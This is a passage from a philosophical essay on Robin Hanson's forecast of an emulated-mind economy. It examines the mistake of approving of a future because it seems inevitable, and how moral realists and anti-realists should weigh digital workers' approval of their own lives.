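### Approving of what seems inevitable

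The opposite mistake is to approve of a future because it seems bound to happen. Nebel discusses an example from the philosopher Dale Dorsey about Erin, who spends years trying to become a great dancer. After many rejections, she takes up painting and trains herself to prefer it, to avoid regret. Nebel thinks her new preference may do her good, which is a reason to want it, but it doesn't make a painter's life better for her than a dancer's. In the same way, someone who expects the em era to come whatever anyone does may feel calmer after learning to like it, but that doesn't show whether it would be good.

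Hanson's forecasts could lead a reader into this mistake. He observes in *How Culturally Plastic?* that whenever an older era's values have clashed with the key activities of a new one, the values have given way. This pattern rests on two cases, farming and industry. He applies it to the scanning of human children, since he expects the em economy to need at least dozens of them as a source of flexible young minds, and the first scans would probably destroy the brain. A reviewer doubted that the law would allow this. Hanson answered that a few places would, that they would quickly dominate the rest if the advantage were large enough, and that others would allow it too before that happened. Only global coordination could prevent the scanning.

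He may be right about what would happen. But if destroying a child's brain to copy it is wrong, it is still wrong even if the countries that allow it grow faster. The forecast is still useful to opponents, because it gives them a reason to seek a worldwide ban.

### Whether anyone could be mistaken

Moral realists think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone believes. Anti-realists deny this, and think that moral judgements ultimately express the values of whoever makes them. The choice between these views matters when digital workers approve of lives that we would call impoverished. It makes no difference if the workers are miserable and hate their lives, since their values and ours would agree.

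For a realist, we and the workers can't both be right, and each side's opinion is evidence. The workers know far more than we do about what their lives are like, but somebody selected them for their liking of those lives. Suppose a worker's life is worth −2 if our values are correct and +3 if hers are, and let p be the probability that ours are correct. Its expected value is

p × (−2) + (1 − p) × 3

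which is positive as long as p is below 60%. A realist could therefore think that our values are probably correct and still expect the workers' lives to be good.

Anti-realism gives us no reason to adopt the workers' values in place of ours, because on that view neither set of values is more correct than the other. An anti-realist can follow Alexander and defend her own values. She can still take Hanson's advice, because she may be wrong about what the workers' lives are like, or about which of her own opinions she would keep if she knew more.

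The reversal test has less force for her. Nebel argues that if reasons come only from people's preferences, even someone who is well informed and thinking clearly can rationally prefer the world as it is. She would have to revise that preference only if it conflicted with other things she cared about more.

She also has no probability like p to estimate. She may want to give the workers' values some weight, perhaps because she cares about people living as they think best. With the ratings above, giving their values more than 40% of the weight would make her verdict favourable. But the weight she chose would depend on how much she cares about their opinion, and no discovery about the workers could show that it was wrong.
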